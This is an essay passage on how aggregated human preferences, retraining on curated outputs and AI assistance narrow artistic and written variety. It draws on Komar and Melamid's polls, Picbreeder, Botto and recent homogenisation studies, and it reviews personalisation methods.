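In 1993 Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid, artists who had emigrated from the Soviet Union to the United States, decided to find out what art Americans wanted. They raised $40,000 and hired a market-research firm. Dia Center for the Arts' *USA's Most Wanted* records that the firm telephoned 1,001 adults that December and typically questioned each for 24 minutes. The questions covered colours, subjects, sizes and brushstrokes, among other things. According to The Attic's *Art by Popular Demand*, 88 per cent preferred outdoor scenes, 64 per cent traditional styles, 62 per cent soft curves and 60 per cent realistic pictures. Blue was the favourite colour, with 44 per cent.

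Komar and Melamid combined the popular features in one painting, *America's Most Wanted*. *Komar and Melamid Discover Pleistocene Taste* (Dissanayake, 1998) describes it as a blue landscape with water, distant hills, casually dressed people, George Washington, two deer and a yawning hippopotamus. Its companion, *America's Least Wanted*, is an abstract picture of stark geometric shapes in gold, orange, peach and teal.

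The project grew to cover 14 countries, including China, Kenya and Turkey. Komar and Melamid list the countries in *The Most Wanted Paintings on the Web*, alongside a separate poll of internet users. Nearly every country's most wanted painting was a blue landscape, but Gill notes in *Artist Web Projects Spotlight* that the Dutch favoured abstraction and the French preferred nudes to clothed figures.

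The internet poll received 3,001 responses. Melamid told Hughes (1998), in *Outtakes*, that the respondents preferred artists such as Picasso to realists, and cityscapes to landscapes. They were evenly divided between interiors and outdoor scenes, so the artists painted the view from the terrace of a traditional house towards the Manhattan skyline. The terrace is a simple average of the two preferences, but an even split gives no reason to think that any respondent wanted a terrace.

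Komar and Melamid's paintings look more alike than the polls would justify. ARTMargins' *This is Not a Book* reports that they used an ideal landscape based on the Italian painter Domenichino as a template. When a visitor to the project's website asked why the subjects were so similar across countries, the artists replied that this was their interpretation and invited others to make their own. The respondents agreed on blue and on outdoor scenes, but the artists chose the composition.

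### What the artists and critics concluded

The results disappointed Melamid. He told The Nation in 1994 that he and Komar had planned different pictures for people with different incomes, but dropped the idea because every group wanted much the same thing. He blamed the poll rather than the people. When he and Komar worked in a studio next to a carpet warehouse in New Jersey, customers and delivery drivers watched them paint, and one young man offered $1,000 for a picture that Melamid considered serious art. Melamid concluded that people may need to see examples before they can say what they want.

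ARTMargins quotes Komar as saying that the poll "revealed conformity in the majority" and that he hoped the paintings would horrify people so much that their tastes would gradually change.

The critic Arthur Danto asked in the title of an essay whether a painting can be the most wanted even if nobody wants it. It can, because the poll asked about each feature separately, not about the whole picture. Suppose three people vote on lakes, deer and George Washington, and each dislikes a different one but likes the other two. Each feature wins by two votes to one, but a painting with all three contains something that each person dislikes.

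The American figures allow for this. If 88 per cent want an outdoor scene, 64 per cent a traditional style and 60 per cent realism, as few as 12 per cent could want all three. When the 62 per cent who like soft curves are added, it is possible that nobody wants all four. The real overlap is probably much larger, since people who like traditional styles tend to like realism too, but the published percentages don't show how large.

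Dissanayake's objection would hold even if everyone liked every feature. She argues that people respond to how an artist combines and treats the features, so adding up the popular ones doesn't produce a good picture, just as sex, riches and an evil villain don't necessarily make a good film.

Reward models avoid part of this problem because raters usually compare whole pictures. But a generator can still learn to add pleasing details one by one, such as the decorative lights that training on HPSv2 encouraged.

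Other criticisms of the polls apply to ratings more directly. In the letters that Dia Center for the Arts published, several people complained that the questionnaire made them choose between wild and domestic animals when they wanted no animals. Raters who dislike both pictures in a pair are in a similar position. Ross (1995), in *Poll Stars*, argues that answers to set questions reveal almost nothing about the opinions people might find they shared in a better democracy. This is a criticism of treating an average as if people had formed it together.

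Writers also disagree about why people like blue landscapes. Siedell describes how the philosopher Denis Dutton rejected Danto's cultural explanation and attributed the preference to human evolution. If Danto was right, the polls partly measured which pictures people had already seen, and Dissanayake mentions that western calendar art has spread to countries as different as China and Kenya. This effect of familiarity would resemble the typicality bias in ratings of chatbot answers.

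### Breeding pictures

The Living Image Project, which ran online from September 2006 to November 2007, let visitors vote for their favourites among a set of computer-generated images. After every 300 votes, the program bred a new set by combining the winners and making random changes. *Picbreeder* (Secretan, Beato and colleagues, 2011) reports that 14 months and 8,346 votes produced only 25 generations. Voters also had no way to coordinate, so one person's attempt to turn a blob into a face could cancel out another's attempt to turn it into a fish.

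Secretan and colleagues built a website, Picbreeder, that used the same kind of image but did not pool votes. In both systems, a small network of mathematical functions draws each picture by calculating the colour of every point from its position. Picbreeder showed a user 15 pictures. The user selected one or more, and the program altered or combined the networks behind them to make the next 15. Users could publish results they liked, and anyone else could then "branch" a published picture by breeding from a copy, while the original stayed on the site.

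Branching let users disagree without interfering with each other's work. If one person wanted a face and another a fish, both could start from the same blob and publish what they got. Users could also build on each other's work. On average, a published picture had gone through about 20 generations in its last session and about 151 in total, including those from earlier users' sessions. In the site's first three years, people published more than 7,500 pictures, and 88.1 per cent of these began as branches of another picture.

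Just over 500 people had registered on Picbreeder, and most visitors only looked. One user published more than 2,500 pictures, about a third of the total, and the researchers contributed 827. The ten people who published the most made over half of the top-rated pictures. Picbreeder is therefore good evidence that a few dedicated people can build on one another's work without a common plan, but weaker evidence about what a mass audience would do.

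Picbreeder also collected ratings, so the two kinds of feedback can be compared. Top-rated pictures had about four times as many top-rated "children" as the average picture did, so ratings were some guide to which pictures to breed from. But most top-rated pictures came from parents that weren't top-rated. Breeding only from top-rated pictures would have eliminated most of the routes to later ones. Some of these parents may have missed the top category only because too few people rated them, since a picture needed at least three ratings to qualify and the average picture received 1.37.

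### Stanley and Lehman's argument

Kenneth Stanley, who helped to create Picbreeder, once started breeding from a picture that looked like an alien's face. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018) recounts how he noticed that the eyes had moved down and now looked like wheels. A few generations later he had a picture of a car. He had not been trying to make one, and someone who wanted a car would be unlikely to start from an alien's face.

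Stanley and the computer scientist Joel Lehman argue from such cases that the steps towards an interesting discovery rarely resemble the discovery, so a search that keeps only what looks like its goal will discard them. On this view, Picbreeder's best pictures appeared because nobody was aiming at them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives the example of a user who is breeding a picture of an egg, notices that it has begun to look like a teapot and pursues the teapot instead.

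In *On The Deleterious Effects Of A Priori Objectives On Evolution And Representation*, Woolley and Stanley (2011) tested the idea with a program that tried to evolve pictures from Picbreeder by keeping whatever came closest to each one. It failed to reproduce them, although the same kind of algorithm had produced them when people were choosing. In Stanley's slides, *The Picbreeder Experiment*, the results are still poor after 30,000 generations, about 200 times as many as the average published picture needed.

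This is strong evidence against one way of aiming at a target, but Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) point out in *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* that other methods do better. Gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment that developers use to train generative models, can copy Picbreeder's pictures well when the network's structure is fixed in advance. So the claim that nobody could reach these pictures by aiming at them is too strong. But copying a picture requires already having it, so the result doesn't affect the more important part of the argument, that people couldn't have set the car as a target before anyone had seen it.

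Earle and colleagues also asked whether the rules of Picbreeder were enough to produce its variety. They rebuilt the site and replaced its users with AI models that can interpret images, mainly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models selected, published, rated and branched pictures for 2,000 sessions at a time. The models tended to return to the same few pictures, and the archive filled with dozens of slight variations on foxes and fishbones. On a measure of how widely the pictures were spread, where higher scores mean more variety, the standard version scored 0.614, random selection 0.612 and the human archive 0.681.

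The rules therefore don't guarantee variety if their users have similar tastes. Human users had their own obsessions. One of the most active kept making clean, simple shapes, while others bred insects or faces.

### Botto

Botto combines an image generator with a crowd of voters. The German artist Mario Klingemann designed it with the software group ElevenYellow, and it launched in October 2021. Each week, an online community votes on 350 new pictures, and the winner goes to auction with a digital certificate of ownership. The votes also train a "taste model", which helps select the pictures the community sees next, and they influence the prompts that Botto generates for itself.

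In Botto's original design, the votes influence its prompts and which images it shows, but they don't retrain the image generator. They therefore work more like a curator's choices than like the training described earlier.

To vote, members must hold Botto's own cryptocurrency and commit it to the project, and those who commit more get more votes. Members also stand to gain when the pictures sell well, so their votes may reflect what they expect collectors to buy. The winning pictures therefore can't be taken to represent the average taste of Botto's community, let alone of the public.

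Botto's pictures in 2021 were dreamlike and often fragmented, while later ones show much more coherent scenes. But by then its makers had added newer generators such as Stable Diffusion, which would have produced more coherent scenes however people voted. The community also chooses themes that last several months and affect the prompts. To isolate the effect of the weekly votes, someone would have to run a second Botto with the same generators and themes but random votes.

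### Can training on a score produce anything new?

There is a mathematical argument that a crowd's votes can make existing styles more or less common but can't create a new one. Training on a score only reweights what the starting model can already produce, so a style with a starting probability of zero stays at zero.

The argument is correct about outputs with a probability of exactly zero, but these hardly matter in practice. An image generator that starts from random noise can in principle produce an enormous range of pictures, though most are very unlikely. The practical question is whether voters can find a very rare style and make it common.

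Repeated rounds of training can quickly make a rare style common. Suppose a new style appears once for every million pictures in the usual style, and has the same 0.69 lead in score as style D in the earlier example. At β = 1, one round of training doubles its odds. If the company starts each round from the model it has just tuned, the odds double every round. After 20 rounds they have grown by a factor of 2²⁰, or about 1.05 million, and the new style is about as common as the old one. At β = 0.1, each round multiplies the odds by 1,024, so two rounds are enough.

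The calculation assumes that the reward model scores the new style correctly from the start. Raters who compare a few thousand pictures will probably never see a style that appears once in a million, so the reward model has to estimate its score from similar pictures. If raters have preferred slightly rougher brushwork, for example, the reward model may give an even higher score to brushwork rougher than any they have seen. Training can then move towards a style that no rater has judged, though the estimate may be wrong.

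Pooled votes differ most from Picbreeder when a style doesn't lie in such an obvious direction and takes intermediate steps to reach. In Picbreeder, a step survived if one person found it interesting, whereas with pooled votes, training makes a step rarer unless it scores well with raters in general. A face whose eyes have slipped down to its chin would probably lose a vote against a normal face, and the car that developed from it would then be lost too.

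Collecting new votes in each round could help if people grew tired of a look and began to choose something else. But someone comparing two pictures can't show that they are tired of a quality both pictures share.

### New combinations and new material

Much of what people call a new style combines older ones, and users can make combinations that were rare or absent in the training data. In *Roadmap to Quantum Aesthetics*, Liu and Chen (2026) turned down Midjourney's default styling and blended the word "quantum" with ordinary subjects, using a feature that gives different weights to parts of a prompt. The word alone produced flowing abstract shapes in fluorescent colours. Liu and Chen judged the blend most balanced at a weight ratio of 0.5 for a lamp and 2.2 for a restaurant. The results included a lamp with light glowing from a hollow core.

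Whether this is a new style depends on how different a combination has to be to count as new. Liu and Chen regard image generators as stores of collective visual habits, and they treat the pictures as evidence of how people already imagine the quantum world. Only the two researchers judged the balance. In this example, the combination came from people writing prompts rather than from votes, although votes could spread such a style afterwards.

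Artists can also add material that the generator was not trained on. Rajcic, Llano and McCormack (2024), in *Towards A Diffractive Analysis of Prompt-Based Generative AI*, gave each of seven artists a version of Stable Diffusion trained further on at least 30 of that artist's works. After two weeks, all seven said they preferred it to the ordinary version. One enjoyed seeing something familiar "mixed with something you don't recognise". The study was small, and people may naturally like a program that imitates their work. But it shows a way around the mathematical argument, because training on new examples can make outputs likely that the old model would almost never have produced.

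Communities of users can pass such additions around. The add-on that Disley used to imitate Midjourney came from a member of an online community, and Midjourney's users exchange codes for particular styles. This resembles branching more than voting. A style can survive if a few enthusiasts keep using and modifying it, even if it would lose a poll of all users. A shared style also gives people something to respond to, which a rating button does not. Shared styles aren't necessarily new, however, and many imitate an existing look.

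### Fauvism and the problem of early dislike

Voting seems least suited to styles that most people dislike at first. In 1905, Henri Matisse, André Derain and others showed paintings with intense, unnatural colours at the Salon d'Automne in Paris. The critic Louis Vauxcelles compared the painters to *fauves* (wild beasts), and many visitors laughed. If the visitors' votes had determined what the painters did next, Fauvism would probably have ended there. The divided votes on unconventional photographs in the AVA collection suggest that averaging still puts such work at a disadvantage.

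The objection to averaging votes too early is that the average can't show whether people will come to admire a picture they now dislike. Early dislike is not a sign of quality. Most pictures that the public disliked in 1905 have stayed unpopular, and we remember the Fauves because later viewers changed their minds.

One reply is that a crowd doesn't have to act as a single public. The Fauves needed only a few supporters, such as the American Stein family, who bought Matisse's *Woman with a Hat* from the exhibition. Komar and Melamid's polls also suggest that there are separate publics. The Dutch wanted abstraction, internet users liked Picasso, and Americans who regularly visited museums were less likely to insist on one type of painting. A company that fitted a separate score for each group could serve tastes that a single score would hide.

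Sorting users by their past choices works best for groups that already exist. In 1905 a pollster could not have found an established group of Fauvism's admirers, because people became admirers by seeing the paintings and arguing about them. A company that sorts users this way may therefore recognise a new group only after it has formed elsewhere.

Separate publics can also become repetitive if they don't interact. Earle and colleagues gave their AI users different personalities to test whether this made the archive more varied. With ten personalities, the spread of the pictures fell slightly, from 0.614 to 0.605. Each AI user seemed to keep to its own part of the archive, and one whose instructions mentioned terracotta published a long series of nearly identical reddish squares.

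With 1,000 personalities, the score rose to 0.665, close to the human archive's 0.681. Earle and colleagues suggest that an AI user in a group that large was unlikely to find its own kind of picture among the 100 on offer, so it had to start from one made to another taste. They haven't confirmed this explanation, and 10 to 20 per cent of the pictures in these large groups were unreadable patterns. If the explanation is right, a crowd needs both varied tastes and members who work with pictures they would not have chosen to make in order to find new styles.

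## Effects on people's own work and on later models

A model's narrow defaults would matter less if the people who used it added enough ideas of their own. Researchers test this by comparing the work of people who use AI with that of people who don't. *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) combined 19 such studies, containing 61 measured effects, and found that AI use made people's ideas, designs and texts slightly more alike.

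*Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), a conference paper on the same analysis, puts the average effect at 0.334 standard deviations. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, an AI-assisted piece would score higher on similarity than an unassisted one about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if AI made no difference. A reader comparing a few pieces would probably not notice the difference. The effect held up under the usual checks for publication bias, the tendency of journals to favour striking results.

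The effect also depends on the task. Dolan (2026) reports in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that it was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport. It was weaker in very open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Most of the studies concerned text, so the average is weak evidence about music, and only a few covered work produced outside the laboratory.

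### An experiment with short stories

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) asked 293 people in Britain to write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. They randomly assigned each writer to have no AI help, the option of one story idea from GPT-4, or the option of up to five. Each idea was three sentences long, and writers could not copy and paste it. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing who had used AI.

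Access to five ideas raised novelty ratings by 8.1 per cent and usefulness ratings, which included how publishable a story seemed, by 9.0 per cent. The writers who had scored lowest on an earlier creativity test gained the most, and the highest scorers gained almost nothing.

The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser used embeddings to compare each story with the average of the others in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Similarity rose by 0.87 points for writers offered one idea and 0.72 for those offered five. Each increase was about a tenth of the 8.1-point range across all the unassisted stories. The assisted stories were also about 5 per cent closer to GPT-4's ideas than the unassisted ones, which suggests that writers kept part of what they had read.

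Doshi and Hauser compare writers' use of AI to a social dilemma. Each writer does better by using it, but if all writers use it, readers get a narrower range of stories.

The design probably made convergence more likely, because every writer on a topic sent GPT-4 the same request and couldn't change it. But letting people write their own prompts doesn't remove the effect entirely. Jo and Raghavan's participants could do so, and their texts still converged on most measures.

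### Artists who adopted image generators

Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, studied more than 53,000 artists on a large art-sharing website, including about 5,800 who were known to have started using image generators. They compared changes in the adopters' work with changes in other artists' work over the same period. Adopters posted many more pictures, and people liked their pictures more. The share of views that led someone to mark a picture as a favourite rose from about 2 per cent before adoption to about 3 per cent six months afterwards.

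On average, the subjects of adopters' pictures became less novel. The most novel subjects became slightly more novel, but this increase was only marginally significant. Visual style narrowed more consistently, as both the average and the most novel pictures became less unusual. Zhou and Lee suggest that artists had settled on formulaic prompts and shared add-ons that reliably produce a certain look. Artists decided for themselves whether to adopt AI, so the adopters may have differed from the others in ways the researchers' statistical checks missed.

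A later study of 31,076 artists gives more reason for optimism about the variety of subjects in pictures. In *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025) converted pictures into descriptions of their subjects and identified the ones at the outer edge of the range of ideas. AI-assisted artists produced more of these pictures in total than comparable artists without AI, but the pictures made up a smaller share of their work. For example, an artist who goes from one unusual picture in ten to two in forty makes twice as many, but their share falls from 10% to 5%. Someone browsing at random would therefore see more repetition, even though there would be more new ideas for a person who knew how to search for them.

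At first, a few prolific artists made a large share of these contributions. That changed after the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open model that users can modify. Among artists who went on to use AI, the top tenth produced almost 35 per cent of the group's pictures at the edge before image generators appeared, and about 23 per cent by late 2023. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out visual style, so their result is compatible with the earlier finding that the pictures came to look more alike.

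### AI-favoured words in the news

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for traces of chatbots' vocabulary in news writing. Juzek took sentences from 2020 and 2021, up to 100,000 per language, cut them in half and had GPT-4.1-mini finish them. Juzek then compared short stretches of the model's endings with the original ones to find the words the model overuses. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's endings and 16 of the originals. Verbs with a similar meaning were among the most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

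Juzek then tracked how often published news used the 20 words that the model most overused in each language. Between 2020–21 and 2023–24, these words became 15.1 per cent more common on average, while words that the model uses about as often as people do became 4.5 per cent less common. The overused words rose in 26 languages, including English (25.5 per cent) and German (70.8 per cent), and fell in the other eight, by as much as 33.2 per cent in Persian.

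Some of these changes may come from the collection, because its mix of news sites varies from year to year and Juzek could not correct for this. Some of the words were also becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT. Even where AI caused the increase, the counts don't show whether journalists published a chatbot's sentences or had picked up its vocabulary. Juzek does not conclude that the languages themselves are becoming more alike.

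AI suggestions may affect some writers more than others. Juzek cites Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), who concluded from an experiment with Indian and American writers that the suggestions moved people's writing towards western styles and weakened its cultural nuances.

These results measure the effect of using AI, or changes since AI became common, and do not isolate the effect of preference feedback. A story idea from GPT-4 reflects the model's training data and all of its post-training. Juzek mentions feedback given mostly in English as one possible reason the same ideas recur across languages, but points out that English also dominates the models' original training data.

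### Why people accept the default

People may accept an AI's suggestion that doesn't quite suit them because changing it takes effort. Castro, Gao and Martin (2023) model this choice mathematically in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls*. They represent taste as a position on a line, such as how long someone likes a summary to be, with most people near the average. The AI knows how tastes vary across the population, but not what any one user wants. If a user says nothing, it supplies the average.

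The user can send a message about their taste, and the more effort they put into the message, the more precise it is. The AI then produces

output = w × message + (1 − w) × default

where w is the weight it gives to the message, from 0 for an empty message to 1 for a perfectly precise one. Suppose that tastes have a standard deviation of 1 and that a user's taste is a distance d from the average. Castro and colleagues' assumptions then give an expected loss of

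(1 − w)² × d² + w(1 − w) − (λ/2) × ln(1 − w)

The first term is the error from relying on the default, the second is the error from an imprecise message, and the last is the effort, weighted by λ. An empty message takes no effort but leaves a loss of d², and a perfect message would take infinite effort.

The user chooses the w with the smallest loss or does the job without AI at a fixed cost. If λ is 1 and working alone costs 1.4, users make these choices:

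| Distance from average taste | What the user does | Average distance of the result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Accepts the default | 0 |
| 0.8 | Accepts the default | 0 |
| 1 | Sends a message (w = 0.5) | 0.5 |
| 2 | Sends a message (w = 0.78) | 1.57 |
| 4.5 | Works without AI | 4.5 |

With these numbers, about 61 per cent of people are within 0.87 of the average and accept the default. Work changes most for users just inside this limit, who would have made something noticeably different but don't find the default far enough off to be worth correcting. People with more unusual tastes do correct it, but their results still end up closer to the average than they would like.

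In the basic version of the model, the default is the true average of everyone's tastes. Preference training could move a real product's default away from that average, for example towards the tastes of the people who rate most often. Castro and colleagues found that a biased default pulls users' work in the direction of the bias, even when users try to correct it.

The effect can grow if the developer trains the next AI on what these users produced. Their work is less varied than their tastes, so the new AI's estimate of how much tastes vary is lower, and it gives less weight to messages that ask for something unusual. If the estimated variance fell to a quarter of its earlier value, a message that once moved the output halfway from the default to what the user asked for would move it only a fifth of the way. Unusual requests would then take more effort, so more people would accept the default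 and the next round of training data would be even less varied.

If everyone uses the AI and there is a limit to how unusual tastes can be, all outputs become identical after a finite number of rounds. Without such a limit, outputs may keep becoming more alike, but they never become identical in a finite number of rounds. Castro and colleagues also found that variety never disappears if people can work without AI. Those with the most unusual tastes eventually stop using it, and their work makes the next round of training data more varied. In simulations, variety fell and recovered in cycles.

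In the model, sensible individual choices could reduce variety even if the AI worked perfectly. The model can't predict how quickly this would happen, because Castro and colleagues did not estimate how strongly effort deters real users. They also assume that the AI and the user would do equally good work, whereas many of Doshi and Hauser's writers produced better stories with AI help.

### Stock phrases in prompts

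Users can also cause repetition by asking for the same things. *Patterns of Creativity* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2024) examined two collections of prompts for image generators. One contained 1.8 million prompts from the official Stable Diffusion chat server in October 2022, and the other was an equally large sample from CivitAI, a website where people share modified versions of the model. In both, people returned to a few themes and kept adding phrases about lighting, detail and image quality. Nearly 70 per cent of the CivitAI prompts fell into the lowest of three categories for originality of theme.

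De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic then compared 975 portraits made from prompts with unusual words with 975 made from prompts with common ones. They grouped similar portraits and measured how far each was from the centre of its group. The average distance was 6.75 for the unusual prompts and 5.42 for the common ones, so the portraits from common prompts were more uniform.

The measure of unusual wording also favours long prompts, because it adds up the rarity of the words and then multiplies the total by the prompt's length. Some of the extra variety may therefore have come from longer descriptions instead of rarer words. Users were also partly adapting to the software, which makes their own habits difficult to separate from the model's influence. Early versions of Stable Diffusion needed phrases such as "highly detailed" to produce good pictures, and online guides taught people to use them.

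### Retraining on the pictures people pick

Developers sometimes train models on AI-generated pictures that people have selected. The public dataset JourneyDB, for example, contains pictures that Midjourney's users chose to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses what happens when a developer repeats this process. In each round, the model generates several outputs, a person picks one, and the next model learns to imitate the picked outputs.

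If every output has a score r, and people choose from a very large set with probability proportional to exp(r), each round of retraining on their choices multiplies an output's probability by exp(r) before rescaling. Ten rounds multiply it by exp(10r), which is exactly what preference training does when β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, is 0.1. A developer who only retrains on popular pictures is therefore optimising for preferences even without building a reward model, and every extra round has the same effect as weakening the penalty.

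Choosing from four pictures has a milder effect. In the earlier example of four picture styles, style D scored 0.69 and the others 0. If each style starts as a quarter of the output and people pick according to those scores, D's share rises to 35 per cent after one round, 60 per cent after three and 99 per cent after ten.

Ferbach and colleagues proved that the average of exp(r), where r is an output's score, keeps rising until all the outputs have the same score. The more the scores vary, the larger the guaranteed rise. In the end, the model produces only outputs with the highest score it could reach at the start. Different outputs can remain if they tie for that score, but any output people like even slightly less disappears.

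Adding data from outside the loop in every round prevents this. If half of each round's training data comes from a fixed collection in which the four styles are equally common, D settles at about 37 per cent. Ferbach and colleagues proved more generally that outside data limits how far the model can move, while people's choices still raise its average score. The outside data must be varied, so a collection of web images already full of style D would help much less.

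*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) describes an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. As the researchers retrained it on selected outputs, it produced more and more aeroplanes, the most preferred category. Adding real pictures brought its output closer to the original mix, but a limited amount of real data could not protect the model when some of the selections were malicious.

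#### When people have different favourites

Ferbach and colleagues' result depends on a single score describing everyone's choices. In the original example, three equal groups had A, B and C as their favourites, and D was everyone's second choice. If people always pick the picture they like best and see two at a time, D gradually takes over. If they see four at a time, they often find their favourite among them, and the output settles at about 28 per cent D and 24 per cent each of A, B and C.

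The same tastes can therefore lead to either a single style or a lasting mixture, depending on how many pictures the company shows people. Real users are less consistent than these imaginary ones, but the example shows that retraining on people's choices doesn't always eliminate minority favourites.

#### When tastes follow the model

People's tastes may also change as they see more of a model's work. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory by letting tastes move a little towards the average output in each round. When the model trains only on selected outputs, it can settle on any one of many different items, depending on where it started, because people come to like whichever item dominates. With enough outside data, it always reaches the same final mixture.

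Wei and colleagues call the first outcome "winner lock-in". Their proof applies only when one item already makes up more than three quarters of the output and tastes are already close to it, so it doesn't establish that a slight early lead is enough to cause lock-in. As evidence that tastes can shift, they cite research in which people who used biased writing assistants changed their opinions about the subject. This supports their assumption only indirectly, because a change of opinion about a subject isn't necessarily a change in what someone finds beautiful.

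### Artbreeder's remix parties

Users of the website Artbreeder also build on AI-generated pictures, although the site does not retrain its models on the results while they do so. In its daily "remix parties", Artbreeder posts a picture and people use image generators to alter it, then alter one another's versions. Youngblood, Nusz and Simon (2026) studied 130,882 images from 368 of these parties in *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions*.

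As a party went on, each remix tended to differ less from the pictures it was based on. The subjects also moved towards the site's usual style. The share of close-up portraits of women rose by 3.3 percentage points, while the share of landscapes and architecture fell by 5.1. Overall, the pictures became only slightly more concentrated in a few categories.

The more novel pictures received slightly more likes, about 4 per cent more for each standard deviation of novelty, but not more remixes. People were also less likely to build on complicated pictures. Training on likes could therefore push a model in a different direction from training on remixes, even with the same users.

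Youngblood and colleagues could not tell whether the drift came from the users or the image generators. The generators were trained on existing pictures and may pull remixes towards common subjects regardless of what users want. Picbreeder's drawing programs had no such training, which may help explain why its users found so many unusual pictures. Artbreeder also told users to keep some part of the original, which would have limited how far a remix could depart from it.

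### How serious the risks are

In Castro and colleagues' model, leaving rare preferences out of an AI's training data hurts people with unusual tastes and barely helps anyone else, because people with common tastes accept the default either way. A rare style may remain available, but getting it takes more work. If people stop making that effort, later models will have fewer examples of the style to learn from.

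There are hints that image generators' range of styles has already narrowed. *Visual enumeration remains challenging for multimodal generative AI*, which tested whether generators could draw a requested number of objects, mentions in passing that Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced paintings, clip art and realistic pictures, while the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux kept to a more consistent, realistic look. The requests were simple, and a user who asked for a painting might still have got one. Zhou and colleagues' results also suggest that open models can help people explore unusual subjects when users are free to modify the software.

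The evidence for cultural flattening is still limited. More frequent use of words such as "emphasize" takes little away from a culture by itself. Losing local proverbs, forms of politeness or ways of telling a story would matter much more, but Juzek's word counts can't detect such losses. Agarwal and colleagues' conclusion about Western styles is more worrying because it concerns how people express their own culture.

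Narrower thinking would be more serious than narrower output, because it would continue when people worked without AI. De Rooij and Biskjaer found preliminary signs of this in studies that gave people a new creative task after they had used AI. However, only a few studies tested it, and they do not establish a lasting change in how people think. Psychologists have long known that seeing an example can limit the ideas people have next, whether or not the example comes from AI. A popular chatbot could make this effect more important by giving similar examples to millions of people.

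Audiences and writers also resist homogenisation. Artbreeder's users gave novel pictures more likes, and Juzek cites research suggesting that the best-known AI words may become less common once people notice them. But people can only avoid habits they recognise, and other words that chatbots favour have continued to spread.

Working without AI is much easier for some people than for others. A novelist who finds a chatbot's suggestions dull can ignore them and keep writing, but someone who can't draw depends on the image generator. Castro and colleagues expect the risk of homogenisation to be especially high for tasks like this, where working without AI is difficult.

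## Methods for restoring variety and individual control

Some methods make it easier for users to correct a model's default by recording their tastes or asking about them. Others change the request so that the model gives several different answers, or change the training so that the model is less likely to favour a single answer.

### Profiles and mood boards

According to Midjourney's *Profiles and Moodboards*, personal profiles become stable after about 200 ratings and still improve with 2,000, but users should no longer need 10,000. Users can keep several profiles and choose one or more as their default, so an illustrator could have one for children's books and another for album covers. They can also use someone else's profile by adding its code to a request, according to Midjourney's documentation.

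A mood board is a collection of images that a user uploads to guide the model's output. It can therefore include a photograph or drawing unlike anything the model normally makes. Users can also correct a board easily by adding or removing images. Midjourney then creates a new code for the board, and users can still find the codes for older versions.

When version 8 launched, Midjourney said pictures made with mood boards took four times as long as ordinary ones and cost four times as much "for now". Its announcement of profiles and mood boards gives no figures for how much better people like the results.

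### Learning from written comments

A rating applies to a whole picture, so someone who likes cool colours but dislikes pixel art has to give a single rating to pixel art in cool colours. Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this in *ViPer* by asking people to explain their reactions in their own words.

The user picks some images from a set of about 50 in varied styles and writes what they like or dislike about each. Eight detailed comments can be enough. An AI model turns the comments into lists of liked and disliked features, such as rough brushstrokes or gloomy colours. The system then adjusts every request the user makes:

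adjusted request = request + β × (liked features − disliked features)

The image generator, Stable Diffusion, represents text as lists of numbers, so the system can add and subtract the user's tastes. The user sets β with a slider, where 0 means no personalisation and 1 means strong personalisation. The system makes a similar adjustment at each step of generating the image. None of this requires retraining the generator.

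Salehi and colleagues tested ViPer with 20 people. For each of about 15 requests, a participant ranked eight pictures, one of which followed their own profile. Participants ranked that picture first 86.1 per cent of the time when the other seven had no personalisation, and 65.4 per cent of the time when the other seven followed other participants' profiles. Random ranking would put it first 12.5 per cent of the time.

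The 65.4 per cent result is more informative, because any distinctive style might stand out among seven ordinary pictures. It shows that the system had learned something about each person's taste. But the test was small and measured only immediate reactions, so it can't show whether people would still like their style after a hundred pictures.

To train the model that reads the comments, Salehi and colleagues used GPT-4 to write what each of 5,000 simulated people would say. Real records of people's tastes are hard to obtain. Abdal (2026), in *Visual Personalization Turing Test*, attributes this to privacy concerns and also uses synthetic images.

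ViPer records a user's tastes only once, so it may miss later changes in what they like. In *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Models*, Mo, Ba and colleagues (2025) criticise existing methods for assuming that tastes are fixed. Their system learns from the images a user has liked and disliked and looks for other users with similar tastes. In one example, it matched a new user to an earlier one who also liked landscapes with dramatic skies.

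Grouping similar users can fill gaps in a user's short history, and Mo and colleagues report that their system predicts people's choices more accurately than earlier methods. However, the test uses choices that people have already made, so a system can score well by recommending more of the same, and its score does not improve if it shows someone a style they would come to like later.

### Asking before answering

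A chatbot can also ask the user what they want, as ChatGPT sometimes does when a request is vague. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when a question is worth the user's time.

Suppose a request leaves ten yes-or-no details open and users form two groups with opposite tastes. On each detail, a user shares their group's taste nine times out of ten. Each detail the AI guesses correctly is worth one point to the user. Details the user has to specify are worth nothing overall, because the effort of answering cancels the benefit.

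If the groups are equally large and the AI asks nothing, it guesses five details correctly on average. One question usually reveals the user's group, which raises the average to 9 × (0.9² + 0.1²), or about 7.4. If people shared their group's taste only six times out of ten, the answer would be much less informative, and asking would lower the average from 5 to about 4.7.

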